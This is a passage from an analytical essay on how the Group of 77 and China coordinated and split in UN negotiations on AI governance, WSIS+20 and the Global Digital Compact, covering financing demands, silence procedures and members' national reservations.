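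Many members did not vote, although this result looks like near-perfect unity. Without Palestine, the Group has 133 members with a vote in the Assembly. At most 117 of them voted in favour and two withheld support, so at least 14 took no part. The number is almost certainly much higher, since European and other states outside the Group presumably cast many of the votes in favour. Some missions may have been short of staff, and states that fall too far behind on their UN dues lose their vote. Others may have preferred not to oppose the United States. The defection ratio that Baumann and colleagues use would not count any of these absences.

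The Group had meanwhile begun preparing for the first Dialogue. In a statement of 13 January 2026, it asked for financing, training and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". Much of the rest of the statement came from those of the previous year. The Group repeated, almost word for word, that an intergovernmental focus should inform the Dialogue's location, although the Assembly had already chosen Geneva for 2026 and New York for 2027.

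By 8 April the Group's requests were far more practical. Speaking for the G77 that day, Uruguay asked what had happened to the travel support for developing countries that the resolution encouraged donors to fund. It noted that the proposed programme did not mention the Global Fund on AI, a possible source of money for capacity building. It wanted to discuss AI's effects on jobs, the energy, water and minerals that data centres consume, and unilateral coercive measures. It also asked for more time for ministers. Because many of the Group's delegations are small, it asked the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, to keep avoiding simultaneous sessions.

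Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). UNESCO and the ITU led a joint secretariat, which in practice settled the question that had divided or at least delayed the Group in March 2025. In its G77 statement, Uruguay cited the Panel's preliminary report, which found that computing power, data and expertise were highly concentrated. Uruguay proposed four areas of work: making capacity building a permanent part of international cooperation, putting voluntary financing options into practice, connecting the Dialogue's discussions with projects, and coordinating the UN's agencies. The statement did not name the Global Fund or mention sanctions, both of which the Group had raised in April.

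The co-chairs' summary noted calls for more investment in computing, data and skills in developing countries. These calls matched the Group's position, but the Group was not solely responsible for them. ITU (2026) reported that governments were the only set of participants to rank capacity building first in the written submissions before the meeting, and not all of those governments were from developing countries. The summary also contains no funding commitments. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be a better test of the Group's influence because its co-chairs must hold the consultations on common understandings.

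### The last week of WSIS+20

The WSIS+20 review had ended seven months before the Geneva meeting, with much more difficulty than the AI talks. Kenya's ambassador, Ekitela Lokaale, co-facilitated the review with Albania's ambassador, Suela Janina, and so was drafting for all states instead of bargaining for the Group. In October, Iraq told the co-facilitators that the zero draft should be "more ambitious, forward-looking, and action-oriented", according to G77's *General comments by the delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (2025).

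The final talks, on the second revision, began on 9 December and nearly collapsed, according to CircleID's commentary *WSIS+20*. Two days into a line-by-line reading, delegates had put most of the 127 paragraphs in brackets. The co-facilitators sent out a third revision under a silence procedure. By Friday afternoon, 12 December, a handful of governments had broken silence and challenged 55 paragraphs, and the United States had said it could not support the document. A fourth revision over the weekend also met opposition. The president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, worked out a final text overnight and presented it on Tuesday morning. The Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day, 17 December.

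CircleID does not identify most of the governments that broke silence, so the Group's part in this is uncertain. Much of its account is probably second-hand, because governments had closed the room to everyone else. But the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) shows that the Group itself complained at the adoption about a "lack of transparency" in the final stage. Israel, which is outside the Group and agreed with it on little else, made the same complaint. The president's intervention saved the review but left the Group's 134 governments only about a day to consider a text that their coordinator could no longer change much.

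### The task force on financing

Money was the Group's main demand. In its marked-up copy of the zero draft, the Group asked states to consider a voluntary "Digital Solidarity Fund", restated the old target of 0.7 per cent of national income for development aid, and asked the UN's inter-agency group on the information society for recommendations on financing. An earlier fund of that name came out of the original World Summit and closed in 2009.

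By December the Group was insisting on a task force, a demand CircleID calls a red line. CircleID also reports that the United States, the EU and Britain opposed an independent new institution. *WSIS+20* (2025), an analysis by the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, describes a similar split, in which the United States opposed new financing mechanisms while the EU and others preferred to coordinate existing ones better.

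Under the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), the ITU is to set up an "internal task force" with other UN agencies, within existing resources. It will assess gaps, recommend ways to strengthen financing for developing countries, and report to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development in 2027. The Assembly also invited it to monitor financial commitments. Nearly all of this was already in the UN General Assembly's third revision (2025), so the compromise on financing changed little during the week's other disputes.

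The demand was partly met. No other state or group appears to have made a task force a condition, so the Group can claim more credit for this than for anything in the AI resolution. But the result is modest. CircleID calls the task force a reasonable but very weak compromise, pointing out that the ITU has been analysing infrastructure gaps for more than thirty years. APC, a civil society network, regretted the lack of a serious financing framework. The Group welcomed the task force but urged it to make concrete recommendations on new sources of money. The task force is a large retreat from the Solidarity Fund, but a small gain over the recommendations the Group had asked the same agencies for in the autumn, because a body now has a deadline to meet.

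### AI and common but differentiated responsibilities

On AI, the Group gained less than the final text might suggest. The Assembly called on the UN's inter-agency working group on AI to identify and address gaps in existing training, including through research programmes and a fellowship for government officials. But a fellowship and a research programme appear in the marked-up zero draft without any sign that the Group added them, so the co-facilitators probably proposed them. The third revision reduced them to a research fellowship and "targeted capacity building" for officials. The UN General Assembly's fourth revision (2025) restored the fellowship for officials and the research programmes. The Group may have helped to bring them back, but the drafts don't prove it.

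The Group's own additions were less successful. The final AI chapter omits the Global Fund on AI and the Group's detailed call for AI laboratories, training centres and technology transfer. Global Partners Digital concluded that the outcome largely followed the approach of the EU and others, who wanted to rely on the Global Digital Compact and existing processes.

The final text weakened support even for the Panel that the Assembly had created in August. The Group had wanted to welcome the Panel's establishment, but in the final text states only "note" the Panel and describe the work of setting it up as still "under way". The co-facilitators replaced "welcome" with "note" after the United States had refused to support the third revision, and the United States told the Assembly that it opposed references to the Panel. The change was therefore probably a concession to the United States.

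The Group also failed to secure a mention of **common but differentiated responsibilities**. Under this principle, all states share responsibility for a common problem, but richer states should do more because they have greater means and, in the case of environmental damage, did more to cause it. Governments adopted the principle for the environment at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit. Applied to digital policy, it would strengthen the argument that developed countries are obliged to provide money and technology to others.

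Iraq told the Assembly that the omission weakened the development side of the document and overlooked "structural disparities in capacities and resources among countries". India, speaking for itself, had used almost the same sentences shortly before, so one delegation may have drafted the passage for both. India also called the omission a "dangerous precedent". This is a practical concern because negotiators rely heavily on agreed language, and opponents of the principle can now cite a major digital text that all UN members accepted without it.

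## When do members speak for themselves?

Members of the Group also speak in their own names, even on subjects where the Group has a position. In a national statement, a government may endorse what the chair has said and then add to it or depart from it. Members can also object to a draft on their own, table their own resolutions or work through smaller coalitions. A common position may depend on these options, since a government can let a text pass more easily if it can put its own view on record. In the same negotiation, members' use of them may also be a sign that the common position leaves out much of what they care about.

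### Aligning and adding

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, who co-facilitated the talks on the Global Digital Compact, circulated an outline early in 2024. On 29 February, Marvin Ikondere, a third secretary at Uganda's mission, delivered the G77's fourteen-point reply. The Group wanted the Compact to build on the World Summit on the Information Society, to give priority to digital divides between countries as well as within them, and to address unilateral coercive measures as an obstacle to technology. It asked why the outline had no section on internet governance, and called for international rules on data and for measurable commitments.

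Bangladesh spoke the same day. According to the text published by its Permanent Mission to the UN, it aligned itself with Uganda's statement and then made its own points. A few overlapped with the Group's, such as the request to include internet governance, but most were new. Bangladesh wanted the Compact's principles to include "digital sovereignty", meaning a country's right to regulate its digital environment according to its own values and priorities. It also asked for multilingualism, a gender perspective, assistive technology for people with disabilities and AI whose decisions people can explain. On data, the Group had talked about rules among states and the danger of monopolies, while Bangladesh wanted individuals to receive fair compensation for their personal data.

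The two statements differed slightly on follow-up. The Group welcomed the outline's commitment to "build on existing mechanisms and avoid duplication", while Bangladesh supported the Secretary-General's proposal for an annual digital cooperation forum, which would have been a new meeting. Bangladesh's other additions did the Group no harm, and they meant that Uganda did not have to get 134 governments to agree on payment for personal data. This example best supports the view that national statements relieve pressure on the Group by letting members raise demands without everyone's agreement.

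Some national statements add no demands. At the WSIS+20 meeting in December 2025, the United Arab Emirates aligned itself with the Group and spent much of its remaining time on its own record. The UAE Mission to the UN reported that the country had submitted more than 450 projects to the World Summit's database and received over 60 awards.

### Tabling a resolution

The co-facilitators' February 2024 outline contained only a placeholder for AI, "pending ongoing discussions". The Group asked why and repeated its position that talks elsewhere, including those on a General Assembly resolution on AI, should not pre-empt the Compact. It described those talks as "preliminary attempts" to start a discussion. The resolution was presumably the one led by the United States, which the Assembly adopted in March as resolution 78/265.

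China then tabled its own resolution, on AI capacity building, and the Assembly adopted it in July as resolution 78/311, while the Compact was still under negotiation. The subject was one of the Group's priorities, and in February the Group had asked for capacity building and the transfer of technology and knowledge to developing countries. China therefore had little reason to expect opposition from other members, and by acting alone it kept control of the text and got the credit. Baumann and colleagues heard in interviews that the more important a matter is to a country, the less likely the country is to go through the Group.

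The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, so there is no roll call to show how members divided. But the Group's request did not stop China from starting a parallel process. This suggests that the common position only weakly constrained members, even where they agreed on substance.

The resolutions did not pre-empt the Compact, which went on to provide for the AI Panel and AI Dialogue. Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, finds it incredible that the July draft mentioned neither resolution, although he mixes up which was American and which Chinese.

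### Breaking silence on the Compact

In May 2024 the co-facilitators cut the Compact from more than 70 pages to 13. The G77 welcomed the shorter draft and noted that it included several of the Group's key points, but said it would have to examine the text more closely. On 12 July the co-facilitators put Rev 3 under a silence procedure that ended four days later. Surasky, who co-wrote the interview study, lists the Group among those that broke silence, along with the European Union, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

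Disspain (2024) gives a second, very brief account in *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance*, a message sent to a mailing list on the evening of the deadline. He also names the Group as an objector, but lists India and Russia separately. India may have had objections that the Group did not share, or wanted to add weight to the common ones.

Under this procedure, only challenged passages reopen for negotiation, according to the DNS Research Federation's *Making sense of the internet*. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, listed several of these, including passages on the Internet Governance Forum and a commitment to refrain from internet shutdowns. It did not say who had objected to which. Surasky also lists the sections on AI governance and on monitoring the Compact.

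The previous draft had asked the Secretary-General to establish a Global Fund for AI, but Rev 3 only invited him to develop "innovative financing options". The co-facilitators had also removed a statement that closing digital divides would require adequate and predictable resources, and cut a reference to the Tunis Agenda from the section on internet governance. These changes probably explain at least part of the Group's objection to Rev 3, although neither account gives the Group's reasons. Surasky reports clashes within the Group during the talks that followed.

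The co-facilitators issued Rev 4 on 28 August, with a deadline of 3 p.m. the next day. This time individual members broke silence. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), a newsletter from the company that manages Germany's internet domain, names India, Eritrea and Iran, as well as Russia. It reports that they mainly criticised the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns. The word "including" before the three names suggests that other members objected too.

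These names come only from DENIC. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) reports that more than ten states broke silence on the Compact. This fits DENIC's account, but the report doesn't identify the states or the draft.

Members may have acted individually partly because a coordinator could hardly consult 134 governments in about a day. But the subject also mattered. In February the Group had said that digital cooperation must deliver the "protection and promotion of human rights, including the right to development". Members could all accept that wording and still disagree about whether a government may shut down the internet. The common position therefore did not cover the objection raised by India, Eritrea and Iran, which supports the view that the position was thin.

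The episode also shows that a deal with the Group doesn't guarantee every member's support, since any member can still break silence even if the co-facilitators satisfy the coordinator. The objectors may have gained something by doing so, as the Friedrich Naumann Foundation found the Compact's human rights provisions vaguer at adoption than in the zero draft. CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China*, an article from a think tank on transatlantic relations, instead treats the final inclusion of human rights law as a victory for the West. It also reports that Argentina, a member of the Group, and Russia dissociated themselves from the Compact.

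### Smaller circles

Two smaller coalitions competed for influence during the preparations for the Summit of the Future. According to Baumann and colleagues, one of them, the Pakistan-led Like-Minded Group, had 17 members in January 2024, including China, Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Nigeria and Venezuela. All except Russia belonged to the Group of 77 and China. Members of the Like-Minded Group saw the UN as a forum for sovereign states, and opposed a stronger Secretariat, a larger role for civil society and more progressive wording on human rights and gender.

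The Small States Group, led by Singapore, became an important voice in response. Its 55 members came from both the global North and South, and they wanted a more independent UN, more involvement of civil society, and stronger commitments on human rights and gender equality. The group took positions on the Pact for the Future but did not negotiate as a bloc.

This division helps to explain why the Group's February 2024 statement only asked the co-facilitators to clarify "the way forward" on the participation of companies, civil society and others in the Compact talks. Members who wanted these organisations included and members who wanted them excluded could both support this request, then argue for their own positions elsewhere. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, an account of a consultation on the outline, lists the Group, the Small States Group and the South-East Asian association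 ASEAN among those that gave feedback. A country such as Singapore, which belongs to all three, could have its views put forward several times.

Smaller coalitions can also press the Group's own demands. In September 2024 Pakistan broke silence on behalf of the Like-Minded Group on three paragraphs of the fifth revision of the Pact, according to Global Policy Forum's *Global Policy UN Watch* (2024). One concerned common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle whose absence the whole Group later regretted at the WSIS+20 adoption. By then the coalition listed 16 members and no longer included Nigeria.

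A vote on 22 September showed how loose the Like-Minded Group was. Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact stating that the UN should not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Iran, Nicaragua, Syria, North Korea and Belarus sponsored it. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the African Group supported the motion. The Assembly adopted it by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions.

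Concern for sovereignty had brought the Like-Minded Group's 16 members together, but most of them would not risk the Pact over it. Only four voted against the motion: Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria. Seven abstained, including China, Cuba and Pakistan itself. The other five either supported the motion or did not vote, and one of them, Venezuela, had spoken in favour of the amendment.

The preparations for the summit give some support to both views of the Group. Its members disagreed deeply about what the UN is for, but they negotiated together on development and digital cooperation. Some of Baumann and colleagues' interviewees saw the smaller coalitions as a threat to the Group's unity. The researchers were less worried, because the Group's unity in votes had not declined over the previous decade and subgroups can give minorities a stronger voice.

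### Reservations at the WSIS+20 adoption

When the Assembly adopts a text, states can give an explanation of position to record how they interpret it or which parts they do not accept, without changing the text. The Group and several of its members did so at the WSIS+20 adoption on 17 December 2025. The table is based on Digital Watch's machine-generated transcript, which has some errors.

| Speaker | Main objections | What it did |
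|---|---|---|
| Iraq, for the Group | No mention of common but differentiated responsibilities; diluted wording on coercive measures; no clear approach to misinformation; no reports on digital divides or on AI's effects on jobs | Took part in the adoption while recording "substantive and procedural reservations" |
| Saudi Arabia | Sexual and gender-based violence; sexual and reproductive health; "community networks", a term it considered undefined | Entered reservations on specific paragraphs |
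| Nigeria | Sexual and gender-based violence; sexual and reproductive health | Aligned itself with the Group and said it would interpret the terms according to its own laws and norms |
| Iran | Human rights; gender terms; weak wording on coercive measures and on cooperation among governments | Dissociated itself from the human rights section and three other paragraphs |
| India | No mention of common but differentiated responsibilities; vague commitments on money and technology; too little on the misuse of online anonymity | Joined the consensus without rejecting any paragraph |
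| Argentina | The 2030 Agenda, the Pact for the Future and the Compact; gender; wording on misinformation and hate speech | Distanced itself from all of these |

India mostly reinforced the Group's complaints. Iran also reinforced them and in places argued the Group's case in more detail than Iraq had. For example, it regretted that a paragraph drawn from the Compact, which reflected an agreed G77 position, had not been acceptable. Members speaking for themselves can therefore add to the common position as well as depart from it.

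Argentina contradicted the Group outright. The Group regretted that the text did not do more about misinformation, while Argentina rejected the existing wording. In the closed negotiations, it had already objected to references to disinformation and hate speech, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*. On this subject Argentina was closer to the United States, which told the Assembly that all speech should be protected. Argentina also rejected the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development plan, on which many of the Group's demands rest. No other member went as far at the adoption, so Argentina's dissent looks more like an exception than a sign that the Group was breaking up.

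States outside the Group also entered reservations. The United States did not call for a vote, but it dissociated itself from all language contrary to its positions. Russia, Ukraine and Israel each rejected particular passages. States often enter reservations when the UN adopts a text by consensus, so reservations alone reveal little about the Group.

### The wording on gender-based violence

The reservations by Saudi Arabia and Nigeria are more revealing because their origins are visible in the Group's own edits to the WSIS+20 zero draft. The co-facilitators proposed a commitment to eliminate "all forms of violence, including sexual and gender-based violence" that occurs through technology or is amplified by it. In the marked-up copy posted by UN DESA, the Group kept "all forms of violence" but bracketed the rest of the phrase and added the note "G77 reserve". It did the same in a later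 paragraph on online crime. It also added that women's participation in the digital world should be "consistent with national priorities", and bracketed the term "reproductive rights" in a paragraph on health.

None of this changed the commitment on violence. The phrase appears in UN DESA's *WSIS+20 Rev1* (2025), dated 7 November, without the words about national priorities. In UN DESA's *WSIS+20 Rev2* (2025), the co-facilitators strengthened the paragraph slightly by calling for women's "safe" participation. They kept the phrase in UN DESA's *WSIS+20 Rev3* (2025) and *WSIS+20 Rev4* (2025), and it is in paragraph 11 of the outcome the UN General Assembly adopted. The wording on health does seem to have changed, since Saudi Arabia and Nigeria objected to "sexual and reproductive health" rather than to reproductive rights.

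Iraq did not mention gender-based violence in the Group's explanation of position. Saudi Arabia, speaking for itself, argued that the issue was outside the scope of the World Summit, and Iran dissociated itself from the same paragraphs. Nigeria responded more mildly, promising to interpret the terms "in line with its national legislation and social and cultural norms". It thus claimed for itself much the same latitude that the Group had sought for everyone with the words "consistent with national priorities".

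The Group's silence probably reflected an old disagreement. Iran, Iraq, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia had opposed the passage on multiple forms of discrimination that Latin American members helped to restore to the resolution on women in development. That dispute ended similarly, with the Assembly adopting the whole resolution by consensus and the states that had voted against the passage dissociating themselves from it. As chair in 2025, Iraq could have repeated its objection in the Group's statement, but it did not.

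The note "G77 reserve" therefore probably marked a lack of agreement more than a shared objection. Some members wanted the phrase removed, others likely wanted it kept, and the reserve did not commit the Group to either view. Once the negotiations were over, the Group had no common position to defend, and the members who objected spoke for themselves. Their national reservations allowed them to accept the outcome without a vote, and the members who supported the phrase did not have to give it up.
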